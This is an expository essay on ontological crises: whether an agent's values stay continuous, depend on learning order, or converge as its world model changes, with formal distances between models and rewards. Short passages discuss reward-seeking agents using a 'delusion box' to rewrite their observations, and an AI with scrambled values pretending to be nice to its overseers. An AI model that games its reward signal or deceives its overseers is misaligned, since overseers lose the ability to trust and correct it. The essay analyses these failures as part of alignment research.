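# Do values stay continuous, depend on the order of learning, or converge as a world model improves?

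## World models, values and the three questions

A *world model* is an agent's representation of what exists, which states are possible and how they change. The agent can be a person or a computer program. The model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states it contains, such as atoms in one model, or people and furniture in another. In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, an agent's values are usually stated in terms of its model. A *utility function* assigns each possible state or outcome in the model a number for how good it is. The numbers have no fixed zero or unit, so doubling them all or adding ten to each doesn't change what the agent wants.

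A *refinement* is a change that makes a world model more accurate or more detailed. Most refinements don't change an agent's values, but some remove from the model the things those values refer to. The agent then faces an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc (2011) gives an example from physics in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

His agent knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics temperature depends on how fast the atoms move, so the goal is easy to write down. For a simple gas of $N$ atoms with mass $m$ and speeds $v_i$, the textbook formula is

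$$T = \frac{m}{3Nk}\sum_i v_i^2,$$

where $k$ is a constant of nature. A programmer who wants 293 kelvin (about 20 °C) could then set $U = -|T - 293|$, which is highest when the temperature is exactly right.

Now the agent adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not basic in this model, and de Blanc points out that the new ontology may not include them at all. The function $U$ takes a list of atomic speeds, and a quantum state does not contain such a list. So $U$ is undefined for every state the agent now thinks possible, and the agent cannot rank its plans.

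An agent whose world model changes needs a *translation*, a rule that turns values stated in the old model into values stated in the new one. De Blanc compares the structure of the two models to look for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, then gives each new state $s$ the utility $U(\phi(s))$.

Physics nearly supplies $\phi$, since physicists routinely measure the temperature of quantum systems, but quantum physics has two quantities where the classical agent had one. In a classical gas, the average energy of the atoms' motion rises and falls with the quantity that determines which way heat flows. In quantum matter the two don't always change together, because atoms close to absolute zero keep some energy of motion that no cooling removes. The difference is negligible in an ordinary room. In a cold enough laboratory, an agent that cares about motion and an agent that cares about heat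 flow want different things, though both started with the same $U$, and $U$ gives no reason to prefer either reading.

The essay *ontology identification* finds the same gap in a program that values diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the program discovers atomic nuclei, common sense suggests that "carbon atom" should now mean "nucleus with six protons". The essay calls this step *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it. It also discusses carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, a question that didn't arise under the old values.

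### Three ways that learning affects valuing

Learning often changes what an agent wants without any translation of its values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky's point is that Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along.

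Suppose the diamond has utility 1, an empty box has utility 0, and Fred thinks the diamond is in box A with probability 0.7 and in box B with probability 0.3. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability, so it is 0.7 for box A and 0.3 for box B. Fred looks inside box A, finds it empty, and updates by *conditionalization*, which means he rules out what the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities. The expected utility is now 0 for box A and 1 for box B, so Fred switches to box B even though his utility function hasn't changed.

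Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call a preference like the one for box A *derived*, because it follows from a more basic preference together with some information. *Fundamental* preferences do not rest on other preferences. They say that, in the standard framework of acts, states of the world and consequences, fundamental preferences change when the agent ranks the consequences differently, or when the states, consequences or acts themselves change. The temperature agent is an example of the second kind of change, as are agents that discover new options. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Preference Change*, note that preferences can shift when unforeseen possibilities become known.

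This classification oddly counts even the most faithful translation as a fundamental change, alongside a real change of heart, such as when the child in Strohmaier and Messerli's example wants to be a firefighter but grows up to prefer tax accountancy. The two should be treated separately, because the temperature agent is trying to keep wanting the same thing and cannot tell what that would be, while the future accountant may understand firefighting perfectly well and no longer want it. *A model of non-informational preference change* attributes cases like the accountant's to experiences or psychological changes that alter which features of the options motivate a person.

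Some economists doubt that such cases exist. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* examines the claim that fixed and universal tastes, plus changing information, can explain behaviour in general. If that is right, the accountant's case is like Fred's, but the relevant information is harder to spot. The temperature agent would still be a problem, because its fixed tastes are about states that it no longer believes in.

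### Continuity, path dependence and convergence

Suppose an agent refines its world model many times, producing models $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$. It has a utility function $U_n$ for each model $M_n$, and it gets each $U_{n+1}$ from $U_n by translation. Suppose also that we can measure the distance between two models and the distance between two utility functions. (The second distance is hard to define sensibly, since the functions cover different states and share no unit.) The three questions then have a definite meaning.

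- **Continuity of values:** do sufficiently small changes in the world model produce only small changes in the translated values? Formally, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that any refinement smaller than $\delta$ moves the values by less than $\varepsilon$.
- **Path dependence:** can the same final world model come with different values, depending on the order of the steps that led to it?
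- **Convergence:** do the values approach a fixed limit $U^*$ as refinements continue? Different paths may still have different limits. If the values go on changing and approach no limit, they *drift*.

Answering one of these questions does not settle either of the others. We can show this with a toy agent that has one adjustable number, $w$. The agent values warmth with weight $w$ and quiet with weight $1-w$.

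Suppose $w$ moves by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, reversing direction whenever it reaches 0 or 1. The steps shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, so $w$ keeps moving between 0 and 1 forever. If each refinement of the model is as large as the step it causes, these values are continuous but never converge. They also need not depend on the order of learning, since $w$ could be a function of the current model alone.

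Values can settle and still depend on the order of learning. For example, an agent that permanently adopts whichever of the two meanings of "temperature" it encounters first will settle immediately, but it would have settled on the other meaning if it had read about that one first.

That agent makes one large choice, but continuity would not stop its values from depending on the order of learning. Suppose each biology lesson moves $w$ one hundredth of the remaining way towards 1, and each acoustics lesson moves it one hundredth of the remaining way towards 0, so that no lesson moves $w$ by more than 0.01. The agent starts at $w = 0.5$ and takes a hundred lessons in each subject, which produce the same model in any order. If all the biology comes first, $w$ ends at about 0.30. If all the acoustics comes first, it ends at about 0.70.

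Values can also converge without being continuous. If $w$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the model first contains some tiny detail, and stays at 1 afterwards, then the order of learning doesn't matter and the values have a limit, but one very small refinement changes them completely.

If values are continuous and don't depend on the order of learning, they must converge, provided that the world models themselves approach a final model. When values depend only on the current model and are continuous up to and including the final one, models close to the final model correspond to values close to the final values. Anyone who argues from continuity to convergence therefore also needs to argue that order doesn't matter and that inquiry is heading for a final model.

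The three questions don't arise for Fred's utility function, because it never changes. His derived preferences do change, but a small shift in probability shifts expected utility only slightly. It can still change his choice. Fred takes box A at 0.51 and box B at 0.49, but at those probabilities the two bets are almost equally good. If he learns several facts for certain, conditionalization gives him the same final probabilities, and so the same derived preferences, in whatever order he learns them.

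A change of ontology raises all three questions. Continuity is at issue in every change, because the agent must translate its values into the new ontology. After two or more changes, the result may also depend on the path. An agent that goes from classical to nuclear to quantum physics composes two maps. It ends with the same values as an agent that goes straight from classical to quantum physics only if the composed map ranks quantum states in the same order as the direct map. On convergence, *ontology identification* observes that physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and that something else may underlie them.

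Experiences that change a person's ends raise the question of path dependence most clearly, because an early experience can alter how the person responds to a later one. They also raise the question of convergence, because there is no obvious point in a life when such experiences stop. Yudkowsky thinks that even Fred, if he came from a people who had never heard of AI and had years of education before specifying one, would probably write different AIs in different possible futures.

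### Keeping the old ontology for valuing

Most people still know what they want, even though humans have had quantum physics for about a hundred years. To explain why, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, imagines a household robot that collects spare change and whose world model contains everyday objects. A prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function receives particles where it expects coins. According to Dai, people avoid this because they never replace their everyday model. They still value things using a model in which the self, other people and dumb matter are basic, and they add physics as extra rules that improve their predictions in limited circumstances.

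Dai rightly considers this rather clever. A doctor can use chemistry to predict what a drug will do and then judge the result by whether the patient is in less pain, without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. It also makes values trivially continuous, because they never change.

But the doctor did have to relate the chemistry back to the patient. This takes a map from new states to old ones, which is what de Blanc's $\phi$ is, and people apply it by habit to familiar states. Dai worries about states for which people have no such habit: minds with unfamiliar architectures, people with vast numbers of running copies, and groups that have merged until no boundary separates their members. Someone who wants to give every person equal weight has no ready answer to how much weight a million copies of one person should get.

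One reply is that people already have the translation. The world produces their everyday picture of it, and that picture produces their value judgements, so the two processes together amount to a judgement about the world. That seems right for any state a person could observe and sort into familiar categories, but it doesn't help with the merged minds, which are the cases in dispute. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no solution exists. Evolution put the everyday ontology together piecemeal, and there may be no translation out of it principled enough for people to accept.

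People rely on the everyday ontology for most of their predictions too, but they can use physics where that ontology falls short. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that cannot use anything but its old ontology even to predict, because every hypothesis it can consider is a universe of classical atoms. When this agent encounters quantum experiments, it concludes that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that holds the computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

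### Values over sensory inputs

An agent can avoid translation if its values do not refer to the world. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, which tries to maximise the rewards arriving on a reward channel. More generally, such an agent's utility function assigns a number to each *history*, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops the rewards and allows a much wider range of utility functions, including ones that score histories that end, but all of them still score histories.

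The set of possible histories depends on the agent's sensors and motors, and a better theory of physics leaves it alone. Suppose the temperature agent had valued thermometer readings near 20 °C. It could have gone from classical to quantum physics without the slightest trouble, and every sequence of readings would have kept its number. (A new thermometer with a different scale would be another matter.)

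The agent gives up the region of space, because it has no reason to heat a room if it can warm the thermometer. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward can get at most 1, and honest work yields $\bar r$ on average. If the agent gives probability $P$ to the existence of the box, trying to use it is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. For $\bar r = 0.5$, that is a probability above two thirds, and exploration can push $P$ higher than that.

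Ring and Orseau offer similar arguments, some short of full proofs, that agents seeking reward, a goal stated in observations, or correct predictions all use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge stays out of it, and that agent doesn't value room temperature either. De Blanc rejects sensory values for much the same reason. The people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

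Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes the case for the alternative with his dogs. They are out of sight, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He is evaluating his model of the dogs, since he has no current observation of them to evaluate. His proposed agent does the same. It learns a model $q$ from its history $h$, works out how probable each sequence $z$ of hidden states is, and averages:

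$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

Translation matters again here because Hibbard's utility function $u_q$ depends on the model $q$. The utility of a given history can change whenever $q$ does, whereas for an agent with sensory values it stays fixed. The designer also has to write the values down before the agent has learned $q$, as descriptions meant to match something in it later, such as pictures of a person together with a name and address. Hibbard thinks this should work for agents that people design for the physical world, but accepts that it won't work in every environment. If the descriptions match nothing in the learned model, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

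## What counts as a small change in values

The definition of continuity depends on two distances, one between world models and one between utility functions. Call them $d(M, M')$ and $D(U, U')$, and let $U_{M'}$ be the utility function that an agent with model $M$ and utility function $U$ would get by translation if it adopted model $M'$. Continuity at $M$ then means that every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ has a $\delta > 0$ for which

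$$d(M, M') < \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad D(U, U_{M'}) < \varepsilon.$$

This puts no limit on how small $\delta$ has to be. Values could be continuous even if only refinements smaller than a billionth kept them within 0.01 of where they started, which would be little use in practice. *Lipschitz continuity* is stronger. It requires a single constant $L$ such that, for every refinement,

$$D(U, U_{M'}) \le L \, d(M, M').$$

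If $L = 3$, a refinement of size 0.01 moves the values by at most 0.03.

The difference matters most over a long series of refinements. Suppose the $n$th refinement has size $1/n^2$, so the sizes add up to about 1.64. If the translation is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the values move by at most about $1.64L$ in total, however long the series is. If each change in values can instead be as large as the square root of the refinement that caused it, the translation is still continuous, but the $n$th step can move the values by $1/n$, and the sum of those steps grows without bound.

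### Distances between models

The most direct way to compare two models is by their predictions. If one model gives rain a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.32, they differ by 0.02 on rain and by 0.02 on no rain, for a total of 0.04. If the models share the same states and actions, we can compute this total for each action in each state and call the largest one $\epsilon_T$.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, turns this distance into a limit on how much an agent's expectations can change. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Suppose the two models' rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Then, for any policy and any starting state, the expected totals $V$ and $\hat V$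 in the two models satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace the right-hand side with

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

and prove that nothing smaller will do. Their proof uses a pair of two-state models, which we can think of as a heated room. The room is either warm, with reward 1, or cold, with reward 0. In the old model a warm room stays warm forever. In the new one the heating fails for good with probability 0.01 at each step, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, and the rewards are the same as before.

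| $\gamma$ | Value of a warm room, old model | Value, new model | Difference | Kearns and Singh's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 909 | 9,990 |

Lobel and Parr's limit equals the actual difference in every row. The original limit works well for an impatient agent, but for a very patient one it exceeds the largest value any state could have, so it rules nothing out. The models differ by the same amount in all three rows, but an agent that looks about ten steps ahead can nearly ignore the change, while one that looks a thousand steps ahead loses over nine tenths of the value it expected.

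The lemma does give a Lipschitz result, but for the agent's expectations rather than its values. The agent still wants a warm room as much as before. The lemma also takes $\epsilon_R$ as a premise, so somebody must already know that the two models score the same states similarly. That premise cannot apply to the temperature agent that moves from classical to quantum physics, because its two models share no states to score.

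A distance based on structure does not require shared states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from *bisimulation*, which treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. This is too strict for models with measured numbers. If one state leads to a prize with probability 0.50 and another with 0.51, the two are not bisimilar, though hardly any agent would care about the difference.

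They therefore define a distance between states $s$ and $t$:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big( c_R\,|r_s^a - r_t^a| + c_T\, K_d(P_s^a, P_t^a) \big).$$

Here $r_s^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_s^a$ gives the probabilities of the next states. $K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far probability must be moved between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the distance $d$ between the two states, and $K_d$ is the smallest possible total. The definition is circular because $d$ appears on both sides. Ferns and colleagues therefore start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly, and they prove that the results approach a fixed answer.

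To apply this distance to the prize example, suppose the agent stays forever either with the prize, at reward 1 per step, or without it, at reward 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the distance between having the prize and not having it is 1. The distance between the two starting states is then $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.009$. Ferns and colleagues prove that $c_R$ times the difference in the best achievable value is at most the distance, so the values of the starting states can differ by at most 0.09, which is exactly how much they differ here.

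A distance between states can be extended to a distance between whole models, and Lobel and Parr note that this extended distance can compare models with entirely different states. But an agent in an ontological crisis can't use it to find the rewards in its new model, because the formula already includes the rewards in both models. The agent has to match the models on something else that they share.

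### Distances between values

The numerical difference between two utility functions is a poor measure of how much their preferences differ, because utilities have no fixed zero or unit. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two extreme cases. Multiplying a function by a million changes its values greatly but leaves every preference the same. A function with tiny values is numerically very close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

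The usual remedy is to rescale each function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then take the largest difference $e$ on any outcome. This distance has a useful property: if the agent maximises the new function $U'$ instead of the old function $U$, it loses at most $2e$ by the old standard. The proof takes one line. Let $x$ be the best available option according to $U$, and $y$ the best according to $U'$. Then

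$$U(y) \;\ge\; U'(y) - e \;\ge\; U'(x) - e \;\ge\; U(x) - 2e.$$

The outer steps hold because the functions never differ by more than $e$, and the middle one holds because $y$ is the best option by the new function. The same proof covers gambles, since averaging can't increase the largest difference. The loss can reach the full $2e$. If $U$ gives two options 0.6 and 0.4 and $U'$ gives both 0.5, then $e$ is 0.1, and an agent that follows $U'$ can pick the second option and lose 0.2 by $U$. Skalse and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which switching to any policy that the new function rates higher loses at most $2e$ by the old one.

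Rescaling causes a problem when a refinement adds outcomes. Suppose an agent has scored everything between 0 and 1, and then discovers a possible catastrophe that it scores at −99. After rescaling, all the old outcomes lie between 0.99 and 1. The largest change in score is 0.99, for the old worst outcome, even though the agent makes the same choices as before among the old outcomes.

Counting reversals measures the distance between two functions without a scale, as the share of pairs of outcomes that they rank in opposite orders. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. Only one of the three pairs is reversed, and the agent does what the user wants while A is available. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. The distance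 is one in three whether C is slightly worse than B or a disaster.

We could also measure the loss, meaning how much worse the new favourite is than the old one, judged by the old values. People probably care about this most, but in this example the loss is zero until A disappears, so the measure depends on which options are available. It also assumes the old values are correct, while an agent that has learned something about what is worth wanting would judge its old choices to be the mistake.

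A small average difference between old and new scores, unlike a small maximum difference, does little to ensure that an agent still chooses well by its old values. Suppose an agent scores a million outcomes from 0 to 0.9, and a translation changes one of those scores from 0 to 1. The average error is only 0.000001, but if the agent can bring about any outcome, it will choose the one with the wrong score. It then gets 0 by the old scores when it could have had 0.9. Because the agent maximises, it will find such an error even if every other score is correct.

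Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, takes a similarly dim view of small errors. He sorts ontological crises in AI systems by what they do to the utility function:

- If the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, he sees no danger, but he thinks this very unlikely.
- If the function is so scrambled that nothing the AI does affects its score, the danger is low.
- If the function is scrambled but the AI can still affect its score, the danger is very high.
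- If the new function is the old one with a lot of noise added, the danger is at its greatest, because people would find the change hard to notice.
- With only a little noise the danger is still high, although some safety precautions built into the function might survive.

On this view, danger does not always grow with the distance $D$. The argument relies on bizarre values being easier to detect. One objection is that an AI with bizarre values has just as much reason to keep the humans watching it happy. The objection seems right, since Armstrong himself expects an AI with scrambled values to pretend to be nice.

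### Why reward distances need shared states

Researchers who train AI systems on learned rewards have developed more careful distances. Gleave and colleagues introduced one called EPIC. It is unaffected by scale or by *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over the agent's whole life the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same.

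EPIC removes the shaping from both reward functions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the results over a distribution of possible moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that such a distance has to be a *pseudometric*, meaning that two different functions can have a distance of zero.

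EPIC is a kind of average, so its guarantee is weak. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance, but the multiple includes a factor $K$ for how much more often an optimising agent makes some move than that move's weight in the average implies. If the average weights all moves equally, their upper bound on $K$ is the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is ten trillion for a million states and ten actions.

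STARC is a family of distances that also account for which moves are likely in the environment. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced it, prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small EPIC distance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Any other pseudometric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, and the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

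This is a nearly complete answer for a fixed environment, but it does not apply when the ontology changes. A reward function in this work takes a move, which consists of a state, an action and a next state. Gleave and colleagues define equivalence for a fixed set of states and actions, and Skalse and colleagues define STARC relative to one environment. Computing a correlation requires putting the same move into both functions, but no move fits both the temperature agent's old function and its new one.

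One way around this is to use a map like de Blanc's $\phi$ to carry the old values over to the new states and compare them with the new values there. But if the agent got its new values from $\phi$, the distance is zero however bad the map is.

The other option is to compare how the agent ranks policies, since policies based on its observations make sense in both models. But this would count ordinary learning as a change in values. Fred, who wanted the diamond, ranks "take box B" higher after he looks in box A, though his utility function hasn't changed.

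### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc tries to find $\phi$ from the models themselves. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a *motor symbol*, such as "move left", the state changes, and the agent receives a *sensor symbol*. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ use the same symbols, so he can use them to compare the models.

His $\phi$ gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning identical apart from those names, $\phi$ should match their states one to one. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should come close to a one-to-one match, because two models of the same reality should resemble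 each other.

To get such a map, de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. (He calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or it can translate the new state into old states, predict with the old model, and translate the result back. De Blanc wants the two predictions to agree as closely as possible, and likewise for predictions that start in the old model. He also wants each model to predict the other's sensor readings.

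Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the two models' transition probabilities for action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ hold their probabilities for sensor readings. Following his description, the agent picks $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

(The formula as printed has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.) $D_{KL}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. As Ferns and colleagues note, it is not a true distance. It changes if the two sets swap roles, and it is infinite if one rules out something the other allows.

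De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, but then it discovers that the corridor has five places. He thinks the agent should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, to the place one step short of it.

His program started from random maps and improved them gradually. The table shows the utilities that follow from its best result in ten runs. The last column is for a different agent that wanted to stand in old place 3, one step from the right end.

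| New place | Matching old place | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent ends up with the sensible goal because that goal was a place it could recognise by sight, so its sensors settled the answer. The agent in the last column values the middle of the corridor half as much as its goal. It had never assigned partial value to any place, and it does so now only because the map did not determine what the middle was.

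De Blanc says that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is accurate for the ends, which return to themselves with certainty or very close to it. The middle of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only about 0.28, and otherwise almost always becomes one of its neighbours.

This translation is partly continuous. If two maps send every new state to almost the same distribution over old states, they produce almost the same averages. Any jump must come from the choice of map, and we have some reason to expect such jumps. The program found several local optima, which are maps that no small adjustment improves, so a different run could leave the agent with different values. Even a perfect search can jump between two quite different maps when they fit almost equally well.

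For example, suppose an agent can stay in its room or take a lift that opens at random onto one of two rooms. In its old model, room A hums 50% of the time and room B hums 51% of the time, and the agent wants to be in room A. In its new model, the north room hums 50.4% of the time and the south room 50.6%. De Blanc's criterion matches room A to the north room. If the two new figures were swapped, a change of only 0.2 percentage points in each, the criterion would match room A to the south room and the agent would want to be there instead.

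Both maps match the rooms one to one, so both meet de Blanc's requirement for nearly isomorphic models. Whether the values jumped depends on how we measure the distance between models. If we compare north with north and south with south, as in the simulation lemma, a tiny change in the model has reversed the agent's values. If we ignore the names of the rooms, as de Blanc asks, the two versions of the new model are identical, and the agent wants the quieter room in both.

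### Continuity is empty until the distances are fixed

Any translation can be made continuous if we are free to choose the distances. If every two different models are at distance 1, then $\delta = 1/2$ works for every tolerance, because the only model within $1/2$ of $M$ is $M$ itself. A less obvious trick is to define the distance between two models as the distance between the values that the translation gives them. This makes every translation Lipschitz with $L = 1$, even one that turns a love of diamonds into a hatred of them, because the refinement that caused the reversal then counts as a large change.

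So a claim that values are continuous has content only if the distance between models can be justified independently of the translation. Predictive accuracy might justify it, and so might behaviour. Game theorists have worked out what happens when behaviour defines closeness. In a game, a player's *type* includes her beliefs about the facts, her beliefs about the other players' beliefs, and so on without end. The *product topology* is the ordinary way to compare types. In it, a sequence of types approaches a limit if the beliefs at each level, taken separately, approach those of the limit.

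Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows what this misses. Two players would gain by taking a risky action together, but only in one of two situations, and only the first player learns which one they are in. If it is the right one, her computer emails the other player's computer, and the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. After many messages, each player is sure of the situation, sure that the other is sure, and so on for many levels. Taking the risk together would be reasonable if these levels went on forever, which would make the situation common knowledge. But both players still play safe however many messages get through, even though their beliefs approach common knowledge level by level.

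Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, therefore call two types close if they behave similarly in every strategic situation. For each game and action, they ask how far a player's action can fall short of the best one and still be reasonable, given that the other players reason in the same way. Two types are close if this shortfall is nearly the same for both. They use the email game to show that this kind of closeness is strictly stronger than closeness level by level. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) extends the idea from single types to whole descriptions of who knows what, and counts two descriptions as close when the players' beliefs are very likely to be close.

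Defining closeness by behaviour guarantees the continuity it is meant to test, as the trick with the translated values does, but the definition covers every game, so nobody can fit it to a favourite case. We can similarly define the distance between two world models with the same outcomes as the largest possible difference in an action's expected utility, for any utility function between 0 and 1. This distance is half the total difference in their probabilities, which is 0.02 for the two forecasts of rain. It doesn't depend on what any particular agent wants, but it requires outcomes that appear in both models. After a change of ontology, someone has to translate between the models by deciding which new outcomes count as the old ones.

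## Whether a small change in the model should mean a small change in values

De Blanc matches the states of nearly isomorphic models almost one to one, and his reason for doing so leads to an argument for continuity:

1. The old model resembles reality, and so does the new one.
2. Two models that resemble the same reality resemble each other.
3. When two models resemble each other, the translation should be nearly an isomorphism.
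4. A translation that is nearly an isomorphism changes values very little.

De Blanc states the first three steps, and anyone who wants continuity has to add the fourth. The humming rooms example casts doubt on that fourth step, because a map can match two rooms one to one and still move all the value from one to the other.

The inference that the models resemble each other relies on the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If $R$ is reality, then

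$$d(M_0, M_1) \le d(M_0, R) + d(R, M_1).$$

If the old model is within 0.10 of reality and the new one is within 0.01, they are within 0.11 of each other. This works for any true distance, but only if all three terms use the same one. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc uses, breaks the rule. For three lights that show red with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.14 from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third.)

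An agent's evidence that a model resembles reality comes from the model's predictions. But an isomorphism is a match of structure, and models that make nearly the same predictions can have very different structures.

General relativity, for example, reduces to Newton's theory of gravity when gravitational fields are weak, speeds are low, and pressures and densities are small (*The Riddle of Gravitation*, 2011). The solar system mostly meets these conditions. Even for Mercury, where the two theories disagree most, their predictions for how fast the orbit turns differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century. But Newton's theory treats gravity as a force, and general relativity replaces that force with curved spacetime.

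Suppose an agent wants a crystal to grow without accelerating. In Newton's theory as schools teach it, a crystal on a laboratory bench is not accelerating (if we ignore the Earth's motion), while gravity accelerates a crystal in orbit. In general relativity, the orbiting crystal is in free fall and has no acceleration of its own, while the bench accelerates the other crystal upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. An agent that carries over the word "acceleration" now wants to move its laboratory into orbit, but one that matches states by what it would observe, as de Blanc does, stays at the bench.

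How different Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity look also depends on how physicists write them. Buchert (2023), in *Direct correspondence between Newtonian gravitation and general relativity*, gets from Newton's equations to Einstein's for a simple kind of matter without assuming weak fields or taking the speed of light to infinity. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) uses a geometric version of Newton's theory, which treats free fall as unaccelerated motion, as Einstein's does. In four dimensions and in a stated topology, models of general relativity approach models of this version as the speed of light goes to infinity, but the same limit fails in two dimensions.

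So the crystal agent could move its laboratory merely because someone rewrote Newton's theory, without any change in its predictions. De Blanc's argument therefore needs evidence that two models share a structure, and predictive success alone doesn't provide it. (The same gap opens for a person who accepts that human choices have mechanical causes and goes on predicting them as before.)

### Singular limits

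Physicists often relate a new theory to an old one through a quantity $\varepsilon$ that is effectively zero in the old theory. If the new theory's results smoothly approach the old ones as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the limit is *regular*. If the result at exactly zero is different in kind from the results just above zero, the limit is *singular*. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, illustrates both with simple equations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*.

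As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, the two solutions of $x^2 + x - 9\varepsilon = 0$ approach 0 and −1, which are the solutions at $\varepsilon = 0$. The equation $\varepsilon x^2 + x - 9 = 0$ also has two solutions for small positive $\varepsilon$, about 8.9 and −1,009 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the first approaches 9 but the second goes to minus infinity, so only $x = 9$ is left at $\varepsilon = 0$. An agent that refines its model goes in the other direction, from $\varepsilon = 0$ to a small positive $\varepsilon$. It finds one solution close to the one it knew and another that has no counterpart in its old model.

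Batterman's example of a regular limit in physics is special relativity. A body's momentum is $mv/\sqrt{1-(v/c)^2}$, which approaches Newton's $mv$ at low speeds. At the Earth's orbital speed, the correction is about five parts in a billion, so an agent that cares about momentum could adopt relativity and hardly notice the difference.

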